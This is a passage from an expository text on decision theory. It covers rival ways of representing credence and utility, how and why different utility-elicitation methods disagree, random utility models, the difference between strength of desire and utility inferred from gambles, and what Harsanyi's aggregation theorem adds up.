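The rival accounts so far describe recognisably different people. Ana could be cautious, or she could sell ice cream. Other rivals are stranger, and may not differ from the standard account at all. If we multiply both Ana's credences and her utilities by −1, their products stay the same, and so do her preferences. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* uses this example to show that preferences alone do not settle the sign of either quantity. It also quotes the philosopher Michael Titelbaum on a misunderstanding of representation theorems. A theorem that gives an agent a "unique" probability function does not rule out functions that break the laws of probability, because the function is unique only among those that obey them.

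In 2000, Lyle Zynda used this gap to construct a rival description of the same agent. Take an agent who maximises expected utility with probabilities p, and replace each probability with 9p + 1. The new credences run from 1 to 10, so they are not probabilities. Now change the rule too. For each state, the agent multiplies the utility by the new credence and then subtracts the utility. The total is nine times the old expected utility, so the preferences are the same. Zynda concluded that being representable as having probabilistic credences is not the same as having them. Someone who thinks that credences are real needs a further reason to prefer the standard description, or should accept that only what all the rival descriptions share is real.

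In *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Elliott (2026) asks which of these descriptions are really rivals and compares the standard rule with five others that produce the same preferences. The table applies these rules to an act that pays Ana €100 if it rains and €36 if it doesn't. Her utilities are state-independent, and her standard credence in rain is one half.

| Version | Credence in rain | How the rule combines credences and utilities | Value of the act |
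|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.5 | Multiply each utility by its credence and add | 0.8 |
| Rescaled | 5 | As in the standard version | 8 |
| Affine (Zynda's) | 5.5 | Multiply, subtract each utility once, and add | 7.2 |
| Multiplicative | 3.16 | Raise each credence to the power of the utility and multiply the results | 6.31 |
| Rank-dependent | 0.71 | Use the rank-dependent formula with w(p) = p² | 0.8 |
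| State-dependent | 0.25 | Multiply and add, with doubled utilities in rain and two thirds otherwise | 0.8 |

The rescaled credences are ten times the standard ones, and the multiplicative credences are 10 to the power of the standard ones. In the rank-dependent version, we distort the credences by taking their square roots, and the weighting function undoes this. All six versions rank every act in the same order, even where the values differ.

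### Notation or a different mind?

Constructivists regard credences and utilities as devices for describing preferences. All six versions describe the same preferences, so constructivists have no reason to favour one over another.

Realists have to decide how much of the arithmetic represents something in the agent's mind. A *numerical realist*, in Elliott's terms, thinks that at most one set of numbers is correct, so each of the six versions describes a different mind. Elliott argues that the philosopher Alan Hájek relies on this assumption when he replies to Zynda that non-additive numbers are not probabilities. Hájek is right about the numbers, but a credence is not itself a number, and the same credence might have both a probabilistic and a non-probabilistic description, just as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

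A *scalar realist* accepts the rescaled version as equivalent, since we can multiply all the credences by ten, keep the rule, and get the same preferences. None of the other versions passes this test. Elliott thinks the test is too strict because it rules out changing the credences and the rule together.

Length shows why we should allow this. We usually assign numbers to rods so that when we join two, the number for the joined rod is the sum of their numbers. We could instead assign each rod 2 to the power of its length in metres. Rods of 2 and 3 metres then get 4 and 8, and the joined 5-metre rod gets 32, which is 4 × 8. This replaces addition with multiplication without changing anything about the rods.

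We have to rewrite physical laws to fit the new scale. By Hooke's law, the force needed to stretch a spring is F = kx, where x is the distance stretched and k the stiffness. An unstretched spring has x = 0, which the new scale represents as 1, so putting the new numbers into the old formula gives a force of k for a spring that nobody is pulling. To fix this, we convert force in the same way as length and write the law as new force = (new length)ᵏ. If k is 2 and the stretch is 3 metres, the old law gives a force of 6. On the new scale, the stretch is 2³ = 8 and the force is 8² = 64. This is 2⁶, the old force converted to the new scale, so the two laws agree.

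*Structural realism*, the view that Elliott defends, treats credence in the same way. Credences are real and help to cause preferences, but we can write them in different formats, provided that we convert the rule as well. To decide whether two theories differ only in format, Elliott requires a translation between them with three features:

- It translates credences and utilities separately, so that any credences can still occur with any utilities, as they can in expected utility theory.
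- It converts number by number. Whatever credence 0.5 becomes for one event, it must become for every event, and the same goes for utilities.
- The translated credences and utilities produce the same preferences as the originals.

The rescaled, affine and multiplicative versions pass, so a structural realist regards them as other ways of writing the standard one. The state-dependent version fails the second requirement. €100 has a utility of 1 in the standard version, but in this one it has a utility of 2 in rain and two thirds in dry weather, and no conversion rule can turn 1 into both. The ice-cream seller therefore has a different mind from someone who thinks rain is as likely as not and values money equally in all weather.

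The rank-dependent version is more complicated because it adds a weighting function. This function is usually interpreted as a separate attitude to risk, which is neutral in someone who maximises expected utility. On that interpretation, an agent whose weighting function cancels the distortion in their credences has a different psychology from an expected utility maximiser, even though they make the same choices. Elliott also considers treating the distorted credences and the weighting function as two components of credence in the standard version. Even then, the rank-dependent version gives a more detailed account of the mind, since many pairs of components could produce the same standard credences.

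Elliott's test improves considerably on asking whether two descriptions yield the same preferences, but it does not by itself settle what minds contain. To apply it, we must first decide which quantities in a theory are independent parts of the agent's psychology. Elliott's general version also requires judging which ways of matching up the parts of two theories are natural. In an appendix, Elliott accepts that artificial matchings might support other equivalences, but dismisses them as formal curiosities. Someone who judged naturalness differently could reach different verdicts.

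Elliott also rejects the idea that only what all the equivalent descriptions share is real. Writers after Zynda have usually taken this idea to leave only an ordering of events from less to more probable. Neth is sympathetic to a similar view, on which the comparisons are real and the numbers merely represent them. But the additive and multiplicative scales of length do not share addition, and it is still meaningful to add metres. *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* gives a further reason to think that credence involves more than an ordering. Suppose an agent is indifferent between a gamble that yields one unit of utility if E happens and nothing otherwise, and a gamble that yields three units if E doesn't happen and nothing otherwise. If she values gambles by their probability-weighted average utility, she must take E to be three times as probable as its absence. Her thinking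 E more probable than not wouldn't by itself fix this ratio.

### What carries over to utility

Zynda and Elliott write mainly about credence, and most of their examples don't change utilities, but Elliott's test allows us to transform utilities too. Suppose Ana's utility for each sum x is x/100, and she values gambles by averaging the square roots of their outcomes' utilities. The coin toss between €100 and €36 is then worth 0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √0.36 = 0.8, which is the square root of 0.64, so she values it at €64, as she does under the original account. The two accounts also agree on every other gamble, so no choice can distinguish them, although the coin toss could distinguish the rank-dependent rule from the original account.

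So the interval scale belongs to utilities written in the averaging format. With the square-root curve, the step from €0 to €36 is one and a half times as large as the step from €36 to €100. With the linear utilities, it is only a little over half as large (0.36 against 0.64). The permitted changes of zero and unit preserve each ratio, so they cannot turn one into the other. We can infer which step Ana wants more from her preferences among gambles only after we have chosen a rule.

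For a structural realist, whether there is a real choice between the two accounts depends on where the square root comes from. If it is a fixed part of the rule, the same for every possible agent, then the accounts are like the two scales of length, and it would be a mistake to ask whether Ana's utilities are *really* linear. But suppose strength of desire and caution about risk are separate psychological quantities, and people can differ in both. One person might want each extra euro less than the last and simply average the utilities, while another wants every euro equally and has a cautious attitude that works like the square root. Elliott does not discuss this pair, but the reasoning that separates the rank-dependent version from the standard one applies to them. They would be different minds with identical preferences, and we would need evidence other than their choices among gambles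 to tell them apart.

If "utility" means strength of desire, only the first of these two people complies with the instruction to maximise expected utility. Both prefer €30 to a coin toss for €100, and both obey all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. For the first, €30 satisfies her desires more than the toss does on average. The second wants €100 more than three times as much as €30, so she would do better on average with the toss. A constructivist would deny that they differ in this way. A realist who accepts the difference cannot infer from the fact that someone's preferences obey the axioms that she maximises the expected satisfaction of her desires.

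## Do different ways of measuring utility agree?

If several combinations of a utility function and a decision rule fit the same answers, it makes sense to measure the utilities in more than one way. Under expected utility theory, every sound method should give Ana the same curve, apart from the choice of zero and unit. Agreement would be some evidence that the methods measure the same thing, while disagreement would mean that at least one relies on a false assumption about how she chooses.

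### Five questions with one answer

The table shows five methods and the answers Ana gives if she averages square-root utilities. The last row also assumes that the same curve describes how much she wants each sum.

| Method | Question | Ana's answer | What the experimenter infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalent | What sure sum is as good as a 60% chance of €100? | €36 | u(€36) = 0.6 |
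| Probability equivalent | What chance of €100 is as good as a sure €36? | 60% | u(€36) = 0.6 |
| Lottery equivalent | What chance of €100 is as good as a 50% chance of €36? | 30% | u(€36) = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 |
| Trade-off | A coin toss pays €16 on heads and €4 on tails. If tails paid nothing, what would heads have to pay? Repeat from the new sum. | €36, then €64 | u(€36) − u(€16) = u(€64) − u(€36) |
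| Strength of preference | What sum improves on €16 as much as €16 improves on €4? | €36 | u(€36) − u(€16) = u(€16) − u(€4) |

The first two methods both look for a sure sum and a gamble that the person values equally. The experimenter finds a *certainty equivalent* by fixing the gamble and varying the sure sum, and a *probability equivalent* by fixing the sums and varying the chance of winning. Certainty equivalents can also be checked against each other. In Ana's coin tosses, the utility midpoint between €0 and €100 was €25, and the quarter points were €6.25 and €56.25. She should therefore also value a coin toss between the two quarter points at €25.

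McCord and de Neufville (1986) proposed the third method in *Lottery Equivalents* because people seem to give extra weight to sure outcomes. If neither option is certain, that extra weight can't distort the answer.

The trade-off method, which Wakker and Deneffe proposed in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996), is the one we used earlier to find Ana's utilities without knowing how she weights probabilities. If she gives heads a weight of w, each step from a sum x to the next sum x′ satisfies

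w·(u(x′) − u(x)) = (1 − w)·(u(€4) − u(€0)).

The right-hand side never changes, so the steps are equal in utility. The experimenter only needs to know that w is above zero and doesn't change between questions. The method works even if she merely tells people that the larger prize will "probably" result.

In the last method, people directly compare one improvement with another, or rate outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100, without considering gambles. This is easy, but Wakker and Deneffe object that nothing in expected utility theory implies that such ratings are the utilities whose expectation a person should maximise. The ratings might be a stretched or compressed version of those utilities.

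### Where the answers differ

Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, compared the first two methods in four experiments. They asked people for a certainty equivalent and later for the matching probability equivalent, or the other way round. Probability equivalents gave systematically higher utilities. If the methods agreed, someone who values a 60% ticket at €36 would later match a sure €36 with a 60% ticket. This should hold even if she weights probabilities, because the same weight applies in both questions. So a rule that only adds a weighting function, such as the rank-dependent rule, cannot explain the discrepancy.

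Certainty equivalents do not always agree with each other either. McCord and de Neufville point out that the utility functions from the usual methods depend on the probabilities in the questions. An experimenter who uses 75% tickets may find a different curve from one who uses 50% tickets. They also warn that an early error can spread and grow, because these methods often use one answer to construct the next question.

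Different ways of measuring utility can disagree by enough to change the advice someone receives. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*, cite a study in which the utility of a single health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80 depending on the procedure. Suppose a patient in this state could have an operation with a 65% chance of full health and a 35% chance of death. If full health has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, the operation has an expected utility of 0.65, so she should have it if her current health has a utility of 0.48 and refuse it if its utility is 0.80.

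Wakker and Deneffe tested three methods on the same people. In their first experiment, subjects imagined that they had one of two diseases and had to choose an operation without knowing which disease it was. How long they would survive depended on both the operation and the disease. Wakker and Deneffe kept the answers of 41 of the 54 subjects, leaving out nine who gave incomplete or confused answers and four whom no lifespan was long enough to make indifferent. Each subject's scale ran from 6 years, with a utility of 0, to the subject's last answer in the trade-off questions, which averaged 31.5 years and had a utility of 1. Only 20 subjects answered the probability questions.

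| | Utility 0.25 | Utility 0.5 | Utility 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years with this utility, by the trade-off method | 11.3 | 17.0 | 23.1 |
| Years with this utility, by certainty equivalents | 10.1 | 15.2 | 21.4 |
| Utility of the trade-off years, by probability equivalents | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.88 |

If the subjects had maximised expected utility, the first two rows would match and the last would read 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. All the differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was at the low end, where using probability equivalents more than doubled the measured utility of about 11 years.

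The second experiment used investments whose returns depended on a foreign election, and the researchers analysed 36 people's answers. Here the trade-off method and certainty equivalents gave similar curves, but probability equivalents again gave higher utilities (0.36, 0.56 and 0.79). Expected utility theory therefore failed less badly for money than for years of life, although the trade-off method found utility curves of similar shape for both. Wakker and Deneffe infer that people were more cautious about their lifespan because of how they handled risk, not because their utility function was more sharply curved. However, the trade-off questions always came first, which may have influenced the answers.

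In all these cases, the methods at least agree on which outcomes are better. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported that even how people rank options can depend on the question. They gave people a choice between a gamble with a high chance of a modest prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first but named a higher price for the second. Suppose Ana chooses the safer gamble, but says it is worth €7 and the riskier one €9. Since she prefers €9 to €7, her prices imply that she prefers the riskier gamble, which contradicts her choice. If she really is indifferent between each gamble and the price she names for it, no utility function fits both her choice and her prices, whatever decision rule we combine it with.

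*Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2007) suggests that these *preference reversals* may have been the most serious challenge to the idea that choices reveal preferences. One explanation is that people give more weight to whatever is measured in the same units as their answer, so naming a price in euros draws their attention to the size of the prize. This gives experimenters a reason to find indifferences through a series of choices instead of asking people to name a figure, but it doesn't show which of Ana's two rankings is her real one, or whether she has one.

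### Correcting the answers

The most common attempt to reconcile the methods uses *prospect theory*, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose. In this theory, people weight probabilities, as in rank-dependent utility, and treat outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Losses affect them more than equal gains.

Loss aversion can explain why probability equivalents give higher utilities than certainty equivalents. Suppose that Ana has square-root utilities, takes probabilities at face value, and counts losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, which is the median that Tversky and Kahneman estimated. When we ask what chance of €100 is as good as a sure €36, she thinks of the €36 as already hers. The gamble then offers a gain of 0.4 in utility with probability p, and otherwise a loss of 0.6. She is indifferent when

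p × 0.4 = 2.25 × (1 − p) × 0.6,

which gives p = 0.77. If we assumed that she maximised expected utility, we would conclude that €36 has a utility of 0.77. But if we ask her to price a 60% ticket, she may compare everything with having nothing. She then has no losses to consider, and answers €36, which gives a utility of 0.6. To correct the first answer, we can calculate p/(p + 2.25(1 − p)), which also comes to 0.6.

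Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, proposed corrections of this kind for loss aversion and probability weighting. In their experiment, the corrections removed the discrepancy between the two methods.

Abdellaoui and colleagues then compared four methods, including direct judgements of strength of preference. They used the answers of 47 economics students in Cachan, near Paris, to questions about hypothetical sums of 5,000 French francs (about $830) and more. With the trade-off method, they found six steps of equal utility for each student, which took the average sum from 5,000 to 26,810 francs. Each student also built a similar series by direct comparison, starting from their own first step, and this series ended at an average of 30,161 francs. None of the differences between the two series was statistically significant.

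The remaining two methods used certainty equivalents, which 34 of the students provided. The results agreed with the trade-off method when the chance of the better prize was one third, but not when it was two thirds. In the two-thirds case, the students were indifferent, on average, between 13,329 francs for certain and a gamble that paid their highest trade-off sum with a two-thirds chance and 5,000 francs otherwise. Under expected utility, 13,329 francs would have a utility of 0.67, but the average trade-off answers imply a utility of about 0.45.

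Earlier studies had found that people typically treat a probability of one third as one third, but treat two thirds as if it were about 0.51. With that weight, 13,329 francs has a utility of 0.51, and the remaining difference from the trade-off method was no longer significant. After the correction, statistical tests found no difference between any of the four methods.

This is fairly good evidence that one utility curve can fit several kinds of answer. The researchers took the weight of 0.51 from other people's choices, so they did not choose it to make these results agree. But the students' answers varied so much that the tests could have missed a real difference. The final trade-off sum had a standard deviation of 14,777 francs, and all five averages from direct comparison were 4% to 12% higher than their trade-off counterparts. The study also shows agreement only between group averages.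 Analyses of individual students gave no significant results, so we cannot conclude that the methods would agree about Ana.

Direct comparisons and trade-off questions are also not entirely independent. Abdellaoui and colleagues suggest that a trade-off question prompts people to ask how strongly they prefer one prize to another and to weigh this against a fixed disadvantage. The students might therefore have used the same shortcut for both. The certainty equivalents help address this worry because they come from questions that look quite different.

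Prospect theory has been less successful with other combinations of methods. Bleichrodt and colleagues used five methods to measure the utility of health states. An earlier version of the paper, *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005), reports that 65 economics students in Murcia took part, with a separate session for each method. Three methods compared a sure outcome with a gamble, and the other two compared gambles with gambles. Under expected utility, the first three disagreed with each other and gave higher utilities than the other two. Prospect theory fitted the answers better than expected utility or rank-dependent utility did, but could not explain them all. Its advantage came from the questions with a sure outcome, and expected utility did just as well when both options were gambles.

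In *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion*, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues extended the trade-off method to compare gambles with known and unknown probabilities, and found the same utilities for both. This supports applying utilities measured in one setting to another, as decision analysts do when they measure a patient's utilities with artificial gambles and use them to decide about a real operation.

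A constructivist can accept all the agreement between choice-based methods. It shows that a single utility function, together with a weighting function and a reference point, summarises more choices than were used to estimate it. The agreement with direct comparisons is more surprising to a constructivist, because the students made those comparisons without choosing between gambles.

It is less clear which utilities Ana should use to make decisions. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker recommend using corrected utilities to calculate which option has the highest expected utility. They treat probability weighting and loss aversion as distortions that prevent people from expressing what they value. If Buchak is right that weighting outcomes by rank can be rational, their advice leaves out part of Ana's considered attitude to risk. The experiments cannot show that the weighting is a mistake, even if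 they show that a weighting function improves the fit between methods.

### Choices that vary

So far we have assumed that Ana always answers the same question in the same way, but real people don't always do so. In 1951 Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee published one of the first attempts to measure von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities. Nine Harvard undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard accepted or refused bets over about four months, with a dollar to gamble at the start of each hour. They often accepted a bet on one occasion and refused it on another. They accepted more often as the prize rose, but there was no single prize at which they switched from refusing to accepting. Mosteller and Nogee therefore counted a subject as indifferent to a bet if he accepted it half the time.

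A *random utility model* uses this variation as evidence. It treats the utility of an option as a fixed part plus a random part that changes from one occasion to the next, and the person chooses whichever option has the higher total at the time. The larger the advantage of one option, the more often she will choose it. In the version that comes from the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, the random parts are normally distributed and independent. If x has average utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), then

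P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The *logit* model assumes a slightly different distribution, which gives a simpler formula:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(x) − u(y))/s)),

where s measures the amount of noise.

Ana's utility for €40 is 0.632, and the expected utility of the 60% ticket is 0.6. If the random part of each has a standard deviation of 0.05, Thurstone's formula gives the probability that she chooses the €40 as Φ(0.032/0.071), or about 0.68. The logit model gives 0.66 if s is 0.05. We should therefore expect her to choose the ticket about a third of the time, so choosing it today is no sign that her utilities have changed.

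Noise can even provide an interval scale without gambles. Suppose Dean's snack buyer chooses Jaffa Cakes over a Kit Kat 75% of the time, and a Kit Kat over Lays 75% of the time. In the logit model, odds of 3 to 1 mean that the difference in utility is s ln 3, or about 1.1s. The two differences are equal, so the model predicts that he will choose Jaffa Cakes over Lays with odds of 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Thurstone's model, with the same variance for each snack, predicts 91%.

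But the equal steps depend on how we describe the noise. We could instead give the snacks values of 9, 3 and 1, and suppose that the buyer chooses between two snacks with probabilities proportional to their values. This gives 9/12, 3/4 and 9/10, the same probabilities as the logit model, but the top step is now three times the bottom one. The logit model adds noise that has the same spread at every level of utility, whereas here the noise multiplies utility, so better snacks have more noise. Both descriptions fit his choices equally well, just as different decision rules could fit the same choices between gambles. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling both the utilities and the noise leaves all the probabilities the same.

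With gambles, the noise assumption can also affect which utility curve appears to fit best. *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie* (Stott, 2006) compared 256 versions of prospect theory, each combining a value function, a probability weighting function and a noise function. How well one function performed depended on the others, so an experimenter who reports only a utility curve leaves out the weighting and noise assumptions that helped produce it.

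Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted Thurstone's model to the choices of 23 language models. They wrote 500 descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, presenting the options in both orders. They also fitted utilities to lotteries and compared these with the expected utilities of the prizes. The difference was smaller for more capable models. This tests whether a lottery's utility equals the expected utility of its prizes, because the scale comes from the variability of the choices and does not assume that the two are equal. However, the test relies on Thurstone's assumptions about noise. Also, because the method combines both orders, a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent between all outcomes.

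### Measuring the distance from expected utility

*Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2021) measures how much noise expected utility theory needs to fit someone's choices. It uses experiments in which people divide points between two accounts over 25 rounds. The price of points in each account changes from round to round, and a random draw decides which account pays out, with an equal chance for each.

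Suppose points in the first account cost twice as much as points in the second, and Ana still puts more in the first. If she had swapped the two amounts, she would have had the same chances of the larger and smaller payments, with points to spare. Her choice would make sense only if she treated the first account as at least twice as likely to pay out. Echenique and colleagues let a person's odds differ from the true odds by a factor of up to 1 + e in each round. Their measure of distance is the smallest e for which some utility function that never favours risk for its own sake fits all the person's choices. This e is 1 for Ana's single choice and 0 for someone whose choices fit expected utility exactly.

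They prove that e would be the same if we blamed the errors on misread prices or random changes in utility instead of distorted odds. We can therefore infer from the choices how large the errors must be, but not where they come from.

In data from three large surveys, only five people fitted expected utility exactly. Among the other 3,719, the median e was between 2.1 and 2.7, depending on the survey. An e of 2.5 means allowing for someone to treat a 50% chance as if it were as high as 78%. A single bad choice can raise e, but dropping one or two choices per person did not change the general pattern of results. When Echenique and colleagues tested whether people might have misread prices, they rejected expected utility for only a modest share of people, and that share depended heavily on how much misreading the test allowed.

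Many people's choices were consistent, in that they perfectly fitted *some* ranking of the possible allocations, but were still far from satisfying von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for expected utility. People who did better on tests of reasoning and attention tended to be closer to expected utility, which suggests that some of the departures were mistakes.

Others may have been following a different rule. With the squared weights from earlier, Ana would give the better of two equally likely outcomes a weight of 0.25 and the worse a weight of 0.75, as if the odds were 3 to 1 in favour of the worse. An e of 2 is enough to account for every choice she makes under this rule, so she could score close to a typical subject without making any mistakes in applying it.

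## Does utility inferred from gambles measure strength of desire?

Ana prefers €30 for certain to a coin toss for €100. This may be because she wants each extra euro less than the last, or because she wants every euro equally but is cautious about risk.

To separate these explanations, we need to distinguish the utility we infer from her gambles, u = √x/10, from her *strength of desire*, v, which is how much she wants an outcome apart from any attitude to risk. In the first story, v = √x and she is neutral about risk to v, so u and v differ only in their unit. In the second, v = x and u is a concave function of v, so its graph flattens as it rises. Since u is the same in both stories, so are all her choices among gambles.

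She maximises expected u by taking the €30, which has a utility of 0.55, while the toss has an expected utility of 0.5. In the first story she also maximises expected v, because the €30 has a v of 5.5 and the toss has an expected v of 5. In the second she does not, because those values are 30 and 50. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms can't settle whether she ought to maximise expected v, since she satisfies them in both stories.

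In a third story, Ana's desire for money levels off even faster, and v is the fourth root of x. Then u is proportional to v², so she seeks risk in v even though she looks cautious about money. She chooses the toss over €20, because €20 has a utility of only 0.45 and the toss has an expected utility of 0.5. Yet €20 would take her about two thirds of the way from nothing to what €100 is worth to her, while the toss would take her only halfway on average.

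### Comparing improvements

To find out which story is true, we need information about v that doesn't come from gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* mentions a construction of this kind that Franz Alt published in 1936. It is based on comparing improvements. We could ask Ana whether going from €0 to €30 matters more to her than going from €30 to €100. It does in the first story but not in the second.

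We can then look for the sum that divides the interval from €0 to €100 into two improvements of equal importance. In the first story she says €25, and in the second €50. By dividing each half again, we can approximate the whole curve. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, state the result that this relies on. If a person's ranking of improvements obeys certain axioms, there is a function v such that she prefers w to x more strongly than she prefers y to z if and only if

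v(w) − v(x) > v(y) − v(z).

Like u, this function is unique apart from its zero and unit, so it is an interval scale.

The method assumes that Ana can compare any two improvements and that her comparisons form a consistent order. Her comparisons must also stay consistent when improvements are combined. Suppose she says that going from €4 to €16, from €16 to €36, and from €36 to €64 all matter equally. Then going from €4 to €36 must matter as much as going from €16 to €64. If she denies this, no v fits her answers.

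There must also be enough outcomes to compare, and Dean's snack buyer has only three. If he says that the step from Lays to a Kit Kat is bigger than the step from a Kit Kat to Jaffa Cakes, we learn only that the Kit Kat is more than halfway up from Lays to Jaffa Cakes. Money avoids this problem because there is nearly always another sum between any two. Finally, we have to choose to represent equal improvements by equal *differences* in v. The same answers would also fit a scale on which equal improvements multiply v by the same factor, just as we could assign numbers to lengths so that joining two rods multiplies their numbers.

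Dyer and Sarin regard the axioms as uncontroversial for a rational person and think the difficulty lies in getting the answers. One option is to ask Ana how much she would pay for each improvement. This introduces money as a second good and works only if the strength of her preference for one good doesn't depend on how much she has of the other. It is useless when the improvements are themselves sums of money, because Ana would pay up to €20 to exchange €16 for €36, and up to €28 to exchange €36 for €64, however strongly she desired each improvement.

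That leaves introspection, but the experimenter can't verify what Ana reports by observing her choices. The students in Cachan made such comparisons, and on average their answers came close to the utilities the researchers inferred from gambles after correcting for probability weighting. This is some evidence that the first story is nearer the truth for typical people, though Ana may not be typical.

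### How much of the caution is about risk

If we have both u and v, we can work out how much of a person's caution is about risk. Dyer and Sarin describe a person who is indifferent between three oranges for certain and a coin toss for eight oranges or none. Economists would normally call him risk averse, because the toss yields four oranges on average. But suppose that getting the first three oranges matters as much to him as getting the next five. Then three oranges are halfway between none and eight in strength of desire, which fully explains his indifference without any appeal to his attitude to risk. Dyer and Sarin call him *relatively risk neutral*.

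The standard measure of risk aversion, which the economists John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow introduced, is r(x) = −u″(x)/u′(x), or how fast the utility curve bends relative to its slope. Dyer and Sarin define the same measure for v, m(x) = −v″(x)/v′(x), and say that someone is relatively risk averse at x if r(x) is greater than m(x). For a coin toss, their *relative risk premium* is the amount halfway between the prizes in strength of desire, minus the amount that the person considers as good as the toss. For Ana, r is 0.01 at €50 and the toss for €100 is worth €25, whatever her v is.

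| | v | m at €50 | Halfway point in desire | Relative risk premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First story | √x | 0.01 | €25 | €0 |
| Second story | x | 0 | €50 | €25 |
| Third story | Fourth root of x | 0.015 | €6.25 | −€18.75 |

Mixtures are possible too. If v were x to the power of three quarters, m would be 0.005, half of r. Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, make a similar division within expected utility theory. They argue that a person's attitude to risk depends on how much she values extra money and, independently, on her attitude to "pure risk".

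Dyer and Sarin conjecture that a person's relative attitude to risk is the same whatever is at stake. If so, the distinction would be useful in practice. A car buyer may find it easy to answer questions about gambles over the car's cost but not over its appearance. An analyst could measure u and v for cost, work out the buyer's relative attitude to risk, and apply it to the v for appearance. But the conjecture may well be false. Wakker and Deneffe's experiments suggested that people are more cautious about risks to their lifespan than to their money, although the experiments did not measure v in this way.

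Some theorists have also tried to say which relative attitudes are rational. Dyer and Sarin report an argument by David Bell and Howard Raiffa that relative risk aversion should be constant, so that if every outcome of a gamble improved by the same amount of v, the person's relative risk premium, measured in v, would stay the same. Ana breaks this rule in the second story, since the square root bends less as v rises. But the rule adds to von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and it still permits a wide range of attitudes to risk.

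### Old utility and new utility

The history of utility helps explain the confusion between u and v. According to *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, until the early twentieth century people generally understood utility as a psychological quantity, often the degree of pleasure. When von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to derive an interval scale from preferences among lotteries, some economists thought they had found a way to measure this quantity.

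Daniel Ellsberg argued in a 1954 article on classic and current notions of "measurable utility" that utility inferred from gambles need not measure strength of desire. Older economists had used the term for a quantity that people could assess by comparing satisfactions, without reference to risk. The newer utility numbers were derived from choices among gambles to predict other such choices. A person might have both scales, and they might not match. Dyer and Sarin report that Ellsberg refused to equate the two because the axioms for strength of preference contain no element of risk.

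In *Games and Decisions* (1957), Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa called it a fallacy to say that someone prefers one gamble to another *because* the first has higher utility. Her preferences came first, and the theorist chose the numbers to fit them. They also called it a fallacy to infer strength of preference from differences in utility. For example, Ana's u rises more from €0 to €36 than from €36 to €100, but in the second story she cares more about the second step.

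Their first warning applies to u but not necessarily to v. If v is a real feature of Ana's mind, v and her attitude to risk may well explain why she prefers the €30. The fallacy would be to assume that u can explain this in the same way without showing that u and v coincide.

Arrow had already seen this gap in 1951, in a passage that Broome quotes in *Lessons from economics*. He pointed out that we could replace von Neumann and Morgenstern's scale with its square, and describe the person as maximising the expected *square root* of her utility. Rewriting Ana's utilities this way, as we did earlier, turns the first story into the second. Arrow thought the usual scale was convenient for describing behaviour but had no special ethical significance.

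Maurice Allais went further and held that people have a cardinal utility for outcomes that doesn't depend on risk, and that a rational person may care about both the average of this utility and how it is spread across the possible outcomes. Dyer and Sarin's Ana obeys independence because she still maximises the expectation of *some* function of v, but a person of the kind Allais defended may violate it. If such a person has linear v and the squared weights from earlier, she values a coin toss between €100 and €36 at €52, whereas Ana values it at €64 in all three stories.

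### Harsanyi's theorem and what it adds up

The difference between u and v matters most when someone wants to add utilities across people. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about such sums. Suppose that each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, and so does society's ranking of them. Suppose also that society ranks one lottery above another whenever it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. Then we can represent society's ranking by a sum of the individuals' utilities, if we choose suitable units for them. Harsanyi took this as an argument for utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being.

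The economist Amartya Sen objected that the theorem adds up u, which might not measure well-being. Suppose we must divide €100 between Ana and Ben, who have the same utility function, and that one unit of u counts equally for each. The sum of u is greatest if each gets €50. In the first story, this division also gives the greatest total satisfaction of desire. In the second, every division gives the same total, so a utilitarian who added up v would be indifferent between them. The sum of u favours equality in that story only because Ana and Ben dislike risk. Arrow had complained that adding up u would let people's tastes for gambling govern the distribution of income.

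In the second story, Harsanyi's theorem leads towards *prioritarianism*, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. In *Welfare vs. Utility*, Dietrich (2025) treats u as a hybrid of welfare and people's attitude to risk in their welfare. He argues that the theorem supports prioritarianism if we use a measure of welfare alone.

Harsanyi never accepted the objection. He replied that u mainly serves to show how much subjective importance a person gives to her goals, and he called Sen's alternative terminology a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Broome thinks that Harsanyi was misled by the word "utility", which economists use both for a person's good and for a number that represents her preferences. By definition, a person who maximises expected utility is neutral about risk to utility. This does not show that she is neutral about risk to her good,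 though it can seem to if we also call her good "utility".

Harsanyi held that a person's preferences among lotteries should depend only on how strongly she wants the outcomes. In *Strength of Preference and Risky Choice*, Sarin works out which assumptions she must accept for this to hold. The key assumption is that when two acts differ in only one state of the world, the strength of her preference between them doesn't depend on the outcomes they share in the other states.

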